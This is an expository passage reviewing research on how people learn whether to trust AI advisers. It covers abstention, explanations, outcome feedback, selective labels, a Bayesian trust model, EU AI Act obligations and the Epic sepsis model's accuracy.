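Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how an AI's abstention affects people's willingness to accept the advice it does give. They analyzed data from 455 people who made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message, and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

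One group received advice on all eight decisions. The other group's AI displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four. The researchers told this group that the AI would give a recommendation when its input was judged beneficial, but chose the two decisions at random. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

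The effect depended on how expert people thought they were. Among the roughly one quarter of participants who rated their own financial skill highest, those who always got advice accepted 38% of recommendations, and those whose AI had sometimes abstained accepted 53%. Among everyone else, acceptance was 73% with constant advice and 68% with abstention, a difference that was not statistically significant. The accuracy of people's first choices did not predict their response to abstention.

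Self-rated experts who always got advice accepted less of it as the session went on, and abstention seems to have prevented this decline. Wolczynski and colleagues think it did so by reducing the effort of weighing advice. Self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI could abstain, but the researchers estimate that this accounted for only about 2 percentage points of the increase in acceptance.

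All the advice in this experiment was sound, so accepting more of it could only help. Accepting more advice from a weaker adviser could be harmful. If a user who is right 80% of the time followed an adviser who is right 65% of the time in an extra 15% of their disagreements, regardless of who was right, the user's accuracy would fall by a further 2.3 percentage points. The AI's abstentions in this experiment gave no information about its accuracy, yet they made some people more receptive to its advice. To find out whether abstention helps people deal with a weaker adviser, researchers would need to test an AI that sometimes gives wrong advice and abstains mostly when it would have been wrong.

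### Explanations and partial assessments

An AI can also show how it reached its answer, so that the user can look for mistakes. Mishra and colleagues tested this with 240 people who judged whether the prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs, technical specifications and advice from an AI. The advice was right for 75% of the listings.

Some people saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, or read explanations, or had both. The advice was on the screen from the start, so "followed" in this table means only that the person's answer matched it:

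| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 56% | 62% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63% |
| Overall verdict with explanation | 72% | 60% | 64% |
| Overall and separate verdicts, all with explanations | 77% | 65% | 67% |

People with the fullest display were right most often, but they weren't much better at telling right advice from wrong. They followed right advice more often than wrong advice by 13 points, compared with 12 points for people with the simplest display. They did better mainly because they followed the AI more, and the AI was more accurate than they were. Someone who followed it every time would have been right on 75% of listings.

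Explanations significantly raised accuracy, while the effect of the separate verdicts was not quite statistically significant. The separate verdicts had a clearer effect on reliance, making people more likely to follow both right and wrong advice.

All of this extra reliance came from listings where the two separate verdicts agreed. Showing people this agreement raised the share of right advice they followed from 71% to 80%, and the share of wrong advice they followed from about 63% to 75%. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. The researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was correct.

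This resembles the agreement heuristic, except that people were responding to agreement between two verdicts from the same model, GPT-5.1, so both verdicts could share the same mistakes. Disagreement between the verdicts wasn't a sign of error in this experiment, so the results don't show that people would ignore a useful warning. In a real system, disagreement might be a sign of error, and users could perhaps learn to use it.

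Mishra and colleagues point out that a display that makes people follow the AI more could lower their accuracy if they are more reliable than the AI. Explanations may be more useful to people who can check them against the case or who also learn which answers were right.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), requires companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems to state each system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use (Articles 13 and 15). The high-risk category includes many systems used in lending, recruitment and medicine. The instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect the system's accuracy, which partly addresses the problem that accuracy scores come from cases other than the user's own.

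The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply a system in a way that enables the people who oversee it to understand its capacities and limitations. The overseers must also be able to remain aware that people may rely on its output automatically or too much.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for many systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly beforehand. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states being slow to set up the bodies that check compliance. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in credit assessment and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by safety legislation, such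 as medical devices.

A loan officer's software could therefore come under these rules in 2027 and a radiologist's in 2028. A general chatbot that an office worker asks about a tax rule would usually fall outside them. Older tools may also be exempt. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that high-risk systems in use before the relevant date generally come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. Since August 2026, the Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, but that doesn't tell them how accurate the AI is.

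The amendment also softened a duty to train staff. The original Act required companies that provide or use AI to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of it. The EU concluded that this was too burdensome, especially for small companies, and now requires companies to take steps to help staff develop that understanding.

Even once the postponed duties apply, the instructions will go to the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, which may not pass the accuracy figure on to each radiologist making decisions. Being aware of over-reliance, like discounting advice, doesn't help people tell whether their adviser is a good one. These articles also don't require anyone to measure how accurate users are without the AI, so a hospital could comply and still not know whether the program is more accurate than its radiologists.

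## The view that users need to see outcomes

A published accuracy figure for an AI adviser comes from other people's cases, and users still have to guess their own accuracy. Outcome feedback, which means telling users the correct answer after they have decided, could show them both the AI's accuracy and their own on the cases they are working on. Supporters of feedback think that people can learn whom to trust, and that most experiments understate this ability because participants aren't shown the answers.

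Some of the experiments described earlier fit this view. When Jones and colleagues withheld the correct answers, a chatbot's record stopped affecting whether people followed it. In Jaquiery's experiment with historical dates, only people who got feedback preferred the more accurate adviser. But feedback doesn't always help. Green and Chen found that people who saw outcomes made worse predictions than people who saw only the model's estimate.

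### Synergy with and without feedback

Berger and colleagues checked which of the 74 studies in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues gave participants a chance to learn. In the typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice and without being shown outcomes. Only 10 studies gave any participants the correct answers during the main task, and only three of those reported how people's use of the AI changed over the course of it.

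The re-analysis compares human–AI synergy between results with and without feedback. The figures are on the Hedges' *g* scale, with 95% credible intervals in brackets:

| Results compared | Without feedback | With feedback | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| Only those where the AI gave explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 0.60 (0.00 to 0.94) |

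If participants' accuracy on a task had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the overall difference would be 3.4 points. Of the four synergy estimates, only the one for explanations without feedback is clearly different from zero. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check them against outcomes and so learn how reliable the AI is. They found no evidence that feedback made a difference when the AI gave no explanations.

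This comparison is only suggestive, because none of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally. Studies that gave feedback may have had higher synergy for other reasons, such as easier tasks or AI errors that were easier to spot. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the other factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered. The direction of the effect stayed the same, but this check can't rule out differences nobody recorded. The evidence also comes from few sources. One paper, on beer reviews, Amazon reviews and law-school admission questions, supplied more than a third of the 98 results with feedback, and the 24 results that combined feedback with explanations came from four papers at most.

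The comparison could also understate the effect of feedback, because most studies report an average over all cases, including the early ones, before anyone could have learned much. Berger and colleagues found case-by-case data for three studies. In those studies, people learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had informative signals.

### Experiments that varied feedback

*Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments, with 800 and 711 people. Participants estimated how likely speed-dating couples were to want a second date, first alone and then again after seeing an AI's estimate. After each revised estimate, about half of the participants, chosen at random, learned what the couple had decided. Some also saw a chart of the factors that had influenced the AI.

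Feedback made people move further towards the AI's estimates, by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. They were right to do so, since the AI was more accurate than they were on average. The AI's advice reduced people's average error by 15% to 17% without feedback, and by 18.5% to 22% with it. The extra improvement was statistically significant in the first experiment but not in the second.

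The charts had no detectable effect on accuracy, with or without feedback. This is some evidence against the most striking result in the re-analysis, that explanations and feedback work well together. But participants had only ten scored couples to learn from, and a chart of important factors is only one kind of explanation.

Ahn and colleagues also found that when following the AI had made an estimate worse, people who saw the outcome relied on the AI less for the next couple of estimates, and their next estimate tended to be less accurate. People without feedback didn't reduce their reliance. Relying less after a bad outcome would protect a user from a weaker adviser, but here it led people away from a better one. Even this AI made people's estimates worse in more than a fifth of cases, so one bad case was weak evidence of whether to follow it.

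Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, used an adviser that was less accurate than its users on some cases and more accurate on others. Students judged which way a field of dots was moving and could ask an algorithm for its answer. They knew the algorithm was right 70% of the time. The students were right on about 95% of the easier displays and barely half of the harder ones, so they should have followed the algorithm only on the harder ones.

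In the experiment that varied feedback, 162 students judged six blocks of 80 displays. They asked for the algorithm's answer on only 8% of the easier displays. On the harder displays they asked for it 30% to 40% of the time, although they would have been more accurate if they had always asked for it and accepted it.

Some students saw a summary of their accuracy after each block. Overall, the summaries didn't change how often students asked for help, but their effect depended on the students' training. Among students who had practised only on easier displays, those who saw summaries asked for help less often than those who didn't (15% against 24%). Liang and colleagues suspect that these students used the scores to follow their own progress instead of comparing themselves with the algorithm. Practising on harder displays, with the correct answer after each one, raised requests on those displays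 from 30% to 40%.

Another experiment, with 65 students, added the algorithm's accuracy to the summary. One group also received a hint that following the algorithm on every harder display would improve their score. In a practice block, the students scored 52% on average and the algorithm about 70%. Afterwards, students with the hint asked for the algorithm's answer on 56% of harder displays and the others on 47%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even people who can see that an adviser is better may not use it much. The students had to wait a second for each answer they requested, and some said they wanted to compete with the algorithm.

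*The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, 2024) found a similar result for business decisions. Participants ran an imaginary bread shop and decided how many loaves to order each day. For 30 rounds, an AI suggested an order after they had made their own. The AI earned more than about 91% of all participants did. One group saw the AI's total profit next to their own. At the end, this group rated their trust in AI at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people who saw only the suggestions and a general description of the AI. Yet they followed the AI in 48% of rounds, compared with 45% for the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers recruited the group that saw both profits four months after the others, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

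Feedback may help people keep a realistic view of their own accuracy. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people predict strangers' incomes, first alone, then with an AI that displayed its confidence, then alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time and the participants, when unaided, about 64%. Participants' confidence moved towards the AI's, and without feedback it stayed closer to the AI's after the AI was removed. With feedback it moved less, and by the last stage it was no longer significantly closer than at the start. Participants' unaided accuracy did not change significantly over the three stages. But users need a fair idea of their own accuracy to decide whether to follow the AI or their own judgement, so feedback could help them even when it teaches them nothing about the task.

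Except with the easier dot displays, the AI in all these experiments was more accurate than most of its users, so they mainly test whether feedback teaches people to follow a good adviser. The best evidence that feedback teaches people to resist a bad adviser still comes from the chatbot experiments, in which the bad adviser had been wrong every time.

### Pay and feedback together

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave randomly assigned 450 people to a control group or a group that received both pay and feedback. People in the second group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each problem whether they had got it right. Among people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong, those with pay and feedback rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92% against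 88%). Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents this as the more optimistic finding.

Much of the improvement may have come from effort, though. Each participant also solved one problem without the chatbot, and pay and feedback raised accuracy there too:

| | Control group | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
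| Right when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Chatbot accuracy needed to break even | 31% | 53% |

The last row is calculated from the others. In the control group, correct advice from the chatbot raised accuracy by 26.1 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 11.7, so the chatbot raised accuracy overall if it was right more than 11.7/(11.7 + 26.1), or 31%, of the time. With pay and feedback, correct advice raised accuracy by only 16.8 points and wrong advice lowered it by 18.7. People in this group were right more often without the chatbot, so they had more correct answers to lose, and they still lost many of them to wrong advice. The difference between the two losses, 11.7 and 18.7 points, could be due to chance, because the unaided figures come from only one problem per person.

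The experiment also cannot separate the effect of feedback from the effect of pay. In the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, pay without feedback raised accuracy only a little. The tasks were too different for this to show that feedback caused most of the effect Shaw and Nave found. Trying harder can help someone solve a reasoning problem, but it won't help them recall a detail they have forgotten, such as the colour of a turtle in a cartoon.

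### What each kind of feedback reveals

Shaw and Nave told people whether the answer they had submitted was right. Li and colleagues told people working with an AI adviser whether their first answer, the AI's answer and their final answer were each right. Both are "outcome feedback", but the second makes it much easier to see whether the person or the AI is more accurate.

A total score on final answers is the least useful kind of outcome feedback. A user who is right 80% of the time and follows a 65% accurate adviser in a random half of their disagreements will score 72.5%. So will a user who is right 65% of the time and follows an 80% accurate adviser in a random half of their disagreements. They see the same score, although the first should mostly ignore the AI and the second should mostly follow it.

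Worse, users may blame themselves for a low score that the AI caused. Li and colleagues cite research by Chong and colleagues in which a drop in an AI's accuracy lowered people's confidence in themselves, because it led to more joint mistakes and therefore more negative feedback. People with low confidence were more likely to accept the AI's suggestions. Suppose the 80% user starts following the 65% adviser every time. Their score falls to 65%. If they think this reflects their own ability, they will calculate from the earlier agreement formula that the AI is right 80% of the time, which gives them a reason to keep following it.

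Blame is even harder to assign when there are several advisers. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which people played games with AI advisers that recommended moves at each decision. The outcome was a score at the end of the game. The researchers asked players when they thought each adviser had been wrong, which a final score doesn't show.

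Marking each final answer right or wrong is better. If a question has two possible answers, a user who remembers their own first answer and the AI's can then work out who was right. With more possible answers, someone who switches to the AI's answer and learns that it was wrong still doesn't know whether their own first answer was right, so they can't tell whether the AI's advice made them less accurate.

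The clearest feedback is a running count of the disagreements each partner has won, leaving out cases where both were right or both were wrong. For the user in the example, the formats would look like this after 100 typical cases:

| Feedback | What the user sees | Does it show who is more accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Total score on final answers | 72 or 73 right | No |
| Each final answer marked | 72 or 73 ticks, 27 or 28 crosses | Only if the user remembers both first answers |
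| User's first answer and AI's answer marked separately | 80 ticks for the user, 65 for the AI | Yes, if the user adds them up |
| Running count of disagreements won | User 28, AI 13 | Yes |

A running comparison must use the user's first answers. If it compares the user's final answers with the AI's, the gap shrinks whenever the user follows the AI. In the example, the gap would be 7.5 percentage points instead of 15, and a user who always followed the AI would see identical totals.

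Users may also want to know whether they settle disagreements well. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) measures how often the final answer is right when the person and the AI initially disagreed. The 80% user would score 68% by always keeping their own answer, 32% by always following the 65% adviser, and 50% by tossing a coin. If they score above 68%, they are benefiting somewhat from the weaker adviser.

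Researchers don't yet know which kind of feedback teaches people most. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI's recommendation, participants got no explicit feedback and showed no learning overall. The paper proposes testing feedback on the correct answer, on the AI's accuracy, and on both the person's first judgement and the AI's recommendation. Such a test could show whether people learn how reliable the AI is, how reliable they are, or neither.

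### How many cases it takes

Even with perfect feedback, a user needs enough cases to tell a less accurate adviser from an unlucky one. The difference between the user's and the adviser's scores depends only on the cases that one of them gets right and the other gets wrong. On questions with two possible answers, these are the cases on which they disagree.

Let *w* be the share of disagreements that the user wins. If the two are equally accurate, *w* is one half. With accuracies of 80% and 65% and independent errors, the user wins 28 of every 41 disagreements, so *w* is 0.683. A common standard for such comparisons is a test that finds a real difference 80% of the time (80% power) and reports a difference between equally accurate partners only 5% of the time. The number of disagreements this requires is approximately

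*n* = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*w*(1 − *w*))]² / (*w* − 0.5)².

For *w* = 0.683, the square root is 0.465, the numerator is about 1.88 and the denominator is 0.0335, which gives 57 disagreements. The user and the adviser disagree on 41% of cases, so the user needs about 140 cases (57/0.41).

If the AI is right 75% of the time, the user wins 20 of every 35 disagreements and *w* is only 0.571. The formula then gives 383 disagreements, or about 1,100 cases. Reducing the accuracy gap to a third of its size has made the task about eight times as long. The table gives the results for other advisers to the same 80% user:

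| AI's accuracy | Disagreements the user wins | Disagreements needed | Cases needed | Cases needed for a good guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| 60% | 73% | 36 | 80 | 16 |
| 65% | 68% | 57 | 140 | 27 |
| 70% | 63% | 111 | 290 | 60 |
| 75% | 57% | 383 | 1,100 | 230 |

The last column uses a lower standard. It gives the number of cases after which a user who trusts whoever has been right in more disagreements so far will pick the more accurate partner about 90% of the time. That may be good enough for a decision that is easy to reverse, such as whether to keep consulting a chatbot.

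A weaker adviser is easier to detect when its errors overlap with the user's. In the earlier example, where only the user is right on 20 cases in 100 and only the AI is right on 5, the user is right in 80% of disagreements and needs about 80 cases instead of 140 to detect that the AI is weaker. If the AI is instead right on every case the user misses, the user needs about 190.

A small accuracy gap does less harm per case than a large one, but it can do more harm in total before anyone detects it. A user who tosses a coin at every disagreement makes about 10 extra mistakes over the 140 cases needed to detect the 65% adviser, and about 27 over the 1,100 cases needed to detect the 75% adviser.

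Over 30 cases, the typical length of the experiments in the re-analysis, the 80% user and the 65% adviser would disagree about 12 times. Even a user who kept a perfect count would have only about a one in five chance of meeting the 5% standard. Participants who failed to learn in such short sessions may have seen too few cases. Liang's students had an easier task, because a 25-point accuracy gap on the easier displays would show up within about 35 of them.

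A user can gain even from a less accurate adviser, so whether the advice helps is a separate question from whether the adviser is more accurate. Only the cases where the user switched answers show whether the advice helps. The coin-tossing user switches on about 20 cases in 100 and would need about 280 cases to show that switching lowers their accuracy. The user who accepts 60% of right suggestions and 20% of wrong ones gains 2.2 points of accuracy, but would need more than 2,000 cases to confirm it.

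### What memory can and cannot do

Someone who sees the correct answers but keeps no record can probably still recognise a very poor adviser. When an AI that is right half the time disagrees with the user who is right 80% of the time, the user is right in four out of five cases, so a rough impression after ten or twenty cases will usually be correct.

Memory is less dependable with the 65% adviser. If a user can recall only their last ten disagreements, there is about an 18% chance that the AI was right in at least five of them and so looks at least as accurate as the user. With the 75% adviser the chance is about 44%, so the user's impression is not much better than a guess. Real users may do worse, since they must also remember what they thought before they saw the AI's answer, and Ahn's participants reacted strongly to the case they had just seen.

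More experience doesn't solve the problem if the user remembers only recent cases. At 20 cases a day, a user who counted every disagreement with the AI could detect that the 65% adviser is less accurate than they are in about seven working days, and that the 75% adviser is in about 55. To keep count, the user can write down an answer before looking at the AI's and later record who was right whenever the two differed. For the 65% adviser, the user needs the correct answers to only about 57 of the 140 cases, although ordinary work may not reveal even those.

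## Whether ordinary work produces the outcomes that learning needs

Counting disagreements with an AI adviser can show a user that the adviser is less accurate only if the user later finds out who was right. Experimenters can provide the correct answers, but at work, whether the user finds out mostly depends on what they decided. A doctor who orders a biopsy learns whether the patient had cancer, and a lender who approves a loan learns whether the borrower repays, but they often learn nothing about the patients they send home or the applicants they turn down. The outcomes they see are therefore a biased sample, and this remains true even if, as supporters of feedback can argue, most jobs produce plenty of outcomes over a few years.

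Researchers call this the "selective labels" problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of bail: when a judge refuses it, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the problem is also widespread outside criminal justice, especially where earlier decisions screen people in or out.

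### Which mistakes a biopsy reveals

Suppose a doctor and an AI assess 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer. The doctor correctly classifies 80% of the patients with cancer and 80% of those without it. The AI correctly classifies 65% of each group, and its errors are independent of the doctor's. Only patients who have a biopsy get a definite answer.

| Doctor's first answer | AI's answer | Patients with cancer | Patients without cancer | Biopsy if the doctor ignores the AI? | Biopsy if the doctor always follows the AI? |
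|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | Biopsy | 52 | 63 | Yes | Yes |
| Biopsy | No biopsy | 28 | 117 | Yes | No |
| No biopsy | Biopsy | 13 | 252 | No | Yes |
| No biopsy | No biopsy | 7 | 468 | No | No |

A doctor who ignores the AI orders 260 biopsies and misses 20 cancers, while one who always follows it orders 380 and misses 35. From the biopsy results, the second doctor can see the 135 additional biopsies that found no cancer, but not the 15 additional missed cancers.

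The visible disagreements are even more misleading. The two disagree about 410 patients, and the doctor is right about 280 of them. But a doctor who ignores the AI gets results for only 145 of the 410, and the AI was right about 117 of those. A doctor who follows the AI gets results for the other 265, and finds that their own first answer was right about 252. Whoever makes the decisions looks worse, because cancer is rare and most recommendations to do a biopsy are false alarms. A running count of disagreements would therefore tell a doctor who was rightly ignoring this AI to start following it. (A doctor who tossed a coin at every disagreement would see a fair sample, with a score of about 140 to 65.)

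Sorting the cases by biopsy result works better. Suppose the doctor ignores the AI, which had recommended a biopsy for 52 of the 80 confirmed cancers and advised against one for 117 of the 180 patients who turned out to be healthy. Both figures are 65%, the AI's true accuracy. But the doctor can't work out their own accuracy from these results, because they had recommended a biopsy for all of these patients. If the doctor always follows the AI, they can work out their own accuracy but not the AI's, so they can't compare the two in either case.

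*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) also proposes a worst-case rule, which leaves decisions with the human unless following the AI would reduce losses even on the least favorable assumptions. In the example, with every error counted equally, a doctor who ignores the AI could be anywhere from 176 right answers ahead of it to 354 behind, depending on how many of the 265 hidden patients have cancer. The rule would correctly leave the decisions with the doctor. If the AI were right 90% of the time, it would be at least 64 answers ahead, and under the rule the doctor would follow it. An AI that was only slightly better than the doctor would fail this test, so failing it doesn't prove that an AI is worse.

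### A model of learning from visible outcomes

The fullest analysis of what selective outcomes do to a user's beliefs is by de Véricourt and Gurkan (2022), in *Is your machine better than you?*. It is a mathematical model of a person who supervises a machine over an endless series of similar cases. Each case goes like this:

1. A case arrives that may call for action. For example, the patient may have a cancer that a biopsy would find. The share of cases that call for action is *p*.
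2. The person and the machine each judge whether to act. The machine is either better or worse than the person, who doesn't know which but has a belief *b*, the probability that it is better.
3. The person combines the two judgements, giving the machine's more weight the higher *b* is, and acts if the case seems likely enough to call for it. Someone certain that the machine is better always follows it, and someone certain that it is worse always ignores it.
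4. If the person acts, they learn whether action was needed and update *b*. If they don't act, they learn nothing and leave *b* as it was.

The update in step 4 uses Bayes' rule:

new odds that the machine is better = old odds × (chance that a better machine would give this advice on such a case) / (chance that a worse machine would).

De Véricourt and Gurkan start with two simpler cases. In one, the person always acts on their own judgement and only watches the machine. Their belief about the machine converges on the truth because they can discover its mistakes both when it advises acting and when it advises against it.

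If the person always follows the machine, learning can fail. They see outcomes only when the machine recommends action, so they see its false alarms but never its misses. Each correct alarm raises *b* and each false alarm lowers it. When the condition is common, correct alarms outweigh false ones even if the machine is worse than the person, and the person becomes certain that it is better. When the condition is rare, false alarms can outweigh correct ones even if the machine is better, and the person becomes certain that it is worse.

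In the full model, people switch between these two behaviours as their belief changes. The result depends on whether *p* is above a threshold, which is lower for a better machine than for a worse one:

| The machine is actually | *p* at or below its threshold | *p* above its threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Belief never settles | Belief settles on "better" |
| Worse | Belief settles on "worse" | Belief may settle on "worse" or on "better" |

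Endless doubt is therefore a problem only when the machine is better than the person. Someone who starts to trust it sees too many false alarms and goes back to their own judgement. Doing so shows them how good the machine is, so they start to trust it again. When the machine is worse, the danger is that the person will wrongly trust it forever, which can happen only when the condition is common enough.

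### How a lender could trust a weaker adviser forever

Suppose a lender correctly judges 80% of the applicants who would repay and 80% of those who wouldn't. Four in five applicants would repay, and the lender wants at least an 80% chance of repayment before lending. The AI adviser is right 65% of the time, but the lender knows only that its accuracy is either 90% or 65%.

A lender who is 60% sure of having the better AI expects their AI to be right 80% of the time, which is as often as the lender is right. They follow the AI if they are more than 60% sure, and their own judgement if they are less sure.

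A lender who follows the AI on 100 applications makes 59 loans, of which 52 are repaid and 7 default. Each repaid loan multiplies the odds that the AI is more accurate than the lender by 0.90/0.65, or about 1.4, and each default divides them by 0.35/0.10, or 3.5. Together, the 59 results raise the odds about 3,500-fold. The AI also turned away 28 people who would have repaid, and the lender would have reached the opposite conclusion if those mistakes had been visible.

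A lender who followed their own judgement over the same 100 applications would make 68 loans. The AI would have been right about 44 of these and wrong about 24, which divides the odds that it is more accurate than the lender by about five million. So two lenders with the same AI and the same applicants can become certain of opposite conclusions because one started out more than 60% sure that the AI was more accurate and the other less than 60% sure. Bad luck early on can still lead a trusting lender to stop following the AI, but a lender who starts out 90% sure that the AI is more accurate has at least a 75% chance of following it forever.

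With these accuracies, the threshold for the worse AI is about 67% of cases, so the misplaced trust needs a setting like lending, where most applicants are good. In a clinic where 10% of patients have cancer, a doctor would eventually find out that the AI was worse. (The threshold for the better AI is about 30%, so the same doctor would doubt a better AI forever.)

However, the doctor isn't always safe when the condition is rare. Suppose the AI misses half of all cancers but raises a false alarm for only 6% of healthy patients, and the doctor thinks it might instead catch 90% of cancers and raise a false alarm for 5% of healthy patients. The threshold then falls to less than 4%, so the doctor could trust the AI permanently even if only 10% of patients have cancer. This is because the AI's main fault is missing cancers, and a doctor who follows it can't see the ones it misses.

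### What would rescue the user in the model

These failures occur only when outcomes are missing and the person also ignores what the unverified cases reveal, a habit that de Véricourt and Gurkan call "verification bias". They prove that someone who uses all the available information always learns the truth, even when outcomes are missing.

The lender could do this by looking at the refusals. Out of 100 applicants, the 65%-accurate AI turns down 25 whom the lender would have accepted, while a 90%-accurate AI would turn down only 10. A lender who notices this has evidence against the AI, even without knowing whether any of the 25 would have repaid. In this example, giving the unverified cases just over a third of their correct weight is enough to prevent misplaced trust.

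This applies the agreement heuristic to cases without an outcome, and it has the same weakness. The lender can tell that 25 refusals is too many only if they know their own accuracy and how many applicants would repay, and if the AI's errors are independent of theirs.

De Véricourt and Gurkan find that the same failures can still occur when people mistrust machines in general and give their own judgement extra weight, within limits. Giving extra weight to the machine's visible mistakes, however, protects people from a worse machine. The lender would have to count each mistake about twice, but if they counted it more than about 2.3 times, they might permanently reject a better AI. Some people may already give mistakes extra weight, since participants in experiments by Ahn and colleagues relied on an AI less after seeing it make their estimate worse.

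The model shows what could happen to an idealised person, not how often it happens to real people. That person knows the exact accuracy of both possible machines and has endless time, which makes learning easier than it would be at work. But real people might hear about some of the missing outcomes from a colleague, or become curious and check. The model does show that long experience need not expose a weaker adviser, because experience can strengthen misplaced trust if the user looks only at outcomes that the adviser helped to select.

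### Outcomes that are late, wrong or caused by the decision

A doctor may discover a missed cancer when the patient returns a year later. Late results like this fill some of the gaps, but someone who handles 20 cases a day and waits 60 working days for results will decide 1,200 cases before the first one arrives. If they settle disagreements with the 65% adviser by tossing a coin, they will have made about 90 extra mistakes by then. The supplier may also have replaced the AI, and then the results describe a product the user no longer has.

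Recorded outcomes can also be wrong. If one in ten recorded answers is wrong at random, a user who is right on 80% of cases appears to be right on 74%, and an adviser who is right on 65% appears to be right on 62%. The gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to 12, and the number of cases needed to detect it rises from about 140 to about 220. Random errors only slow learning, but errors that favor the AI can make it appear more accurate than the user. This could happen if whoever records the correct answer has already seen the AI's suggestion.

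A more serious problem is that acting on a prediction can make it come true. Psychologists have written about this since the 1970s. A well-known example is a waiter who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well. He gives those customers better service, they leave bigger tips, and he concludes that he is a good judge. To test his judgement, he would have to give the same service to some of the customers he expects to tip badly.

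An AI adviser can benefit in the same way. Suppose a company mentors the new employees that an AI picks as promising, and mentoring raises anyone's chance of success from 40% to 70%. Even if the AI picks at random, managers will see about 70% of its choices succeed, compared with about 40% of the other new employees. Complete and accurate records of every employee would still show this pattern.

Acting on an AI's correct warning can also make the warning look wrong. If an AI correctly warns that a patient is about to deteriorate, and staff treat the patient in time to prevent it, the record will contain a warning but no deterioration. Someone who counts that as a false alarm will trust the AI less, even though its warning was correct.

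### First answers that change once advice arrives

Even an answer that the user writes down before seeing the advice may not show how accurate they would be without the AI. They may have worked with the AI for months, and what they have learned from it, or stopped practising because of it, affects their first answers too.

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) found such an effect in an experiment with five versions of algorithmic advice on risk. Participants predicted the risk in each case before seeing any advice. In the two versions that used an informed policy to decide when to advise, the algorithm's predictions were more accurate than people's initial ones significantly less often than in the other three. People had apparently learned from the advice and become better at predicting.

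That is a good result for the participants, but it means that their first answers no longer showed how accurate they would have been without the algorithm. A user's first answers could also get worse. Suppose their accuracy falls from 80% to 65% because they have stopped thinking hard before looking at the AI's answer. When the user and the 65% adviser disagree, each will then be right equally often. The user will correctly conclude that the AI is now as accurate as they are, without discovering that they used to be 15 percentage points better.

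### A sepsis warning that followed the doctors

The Epic sepsis model shows several of these problems in a product that hospitals use. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, an American supplier of medical-records software, released the model in 2018 to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

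In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an outside test of the model and found that it predicted sepsis poorly. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites past research on admitted patients in which the model's standard alerts caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of alerts were correct. One of the Michigan researchers said in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong but defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently.

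In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues examined 77,582 hospital stays, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time counting only predictions made before a certain point. The AUROC in the table is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.50.

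| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before staff ordered relevant tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

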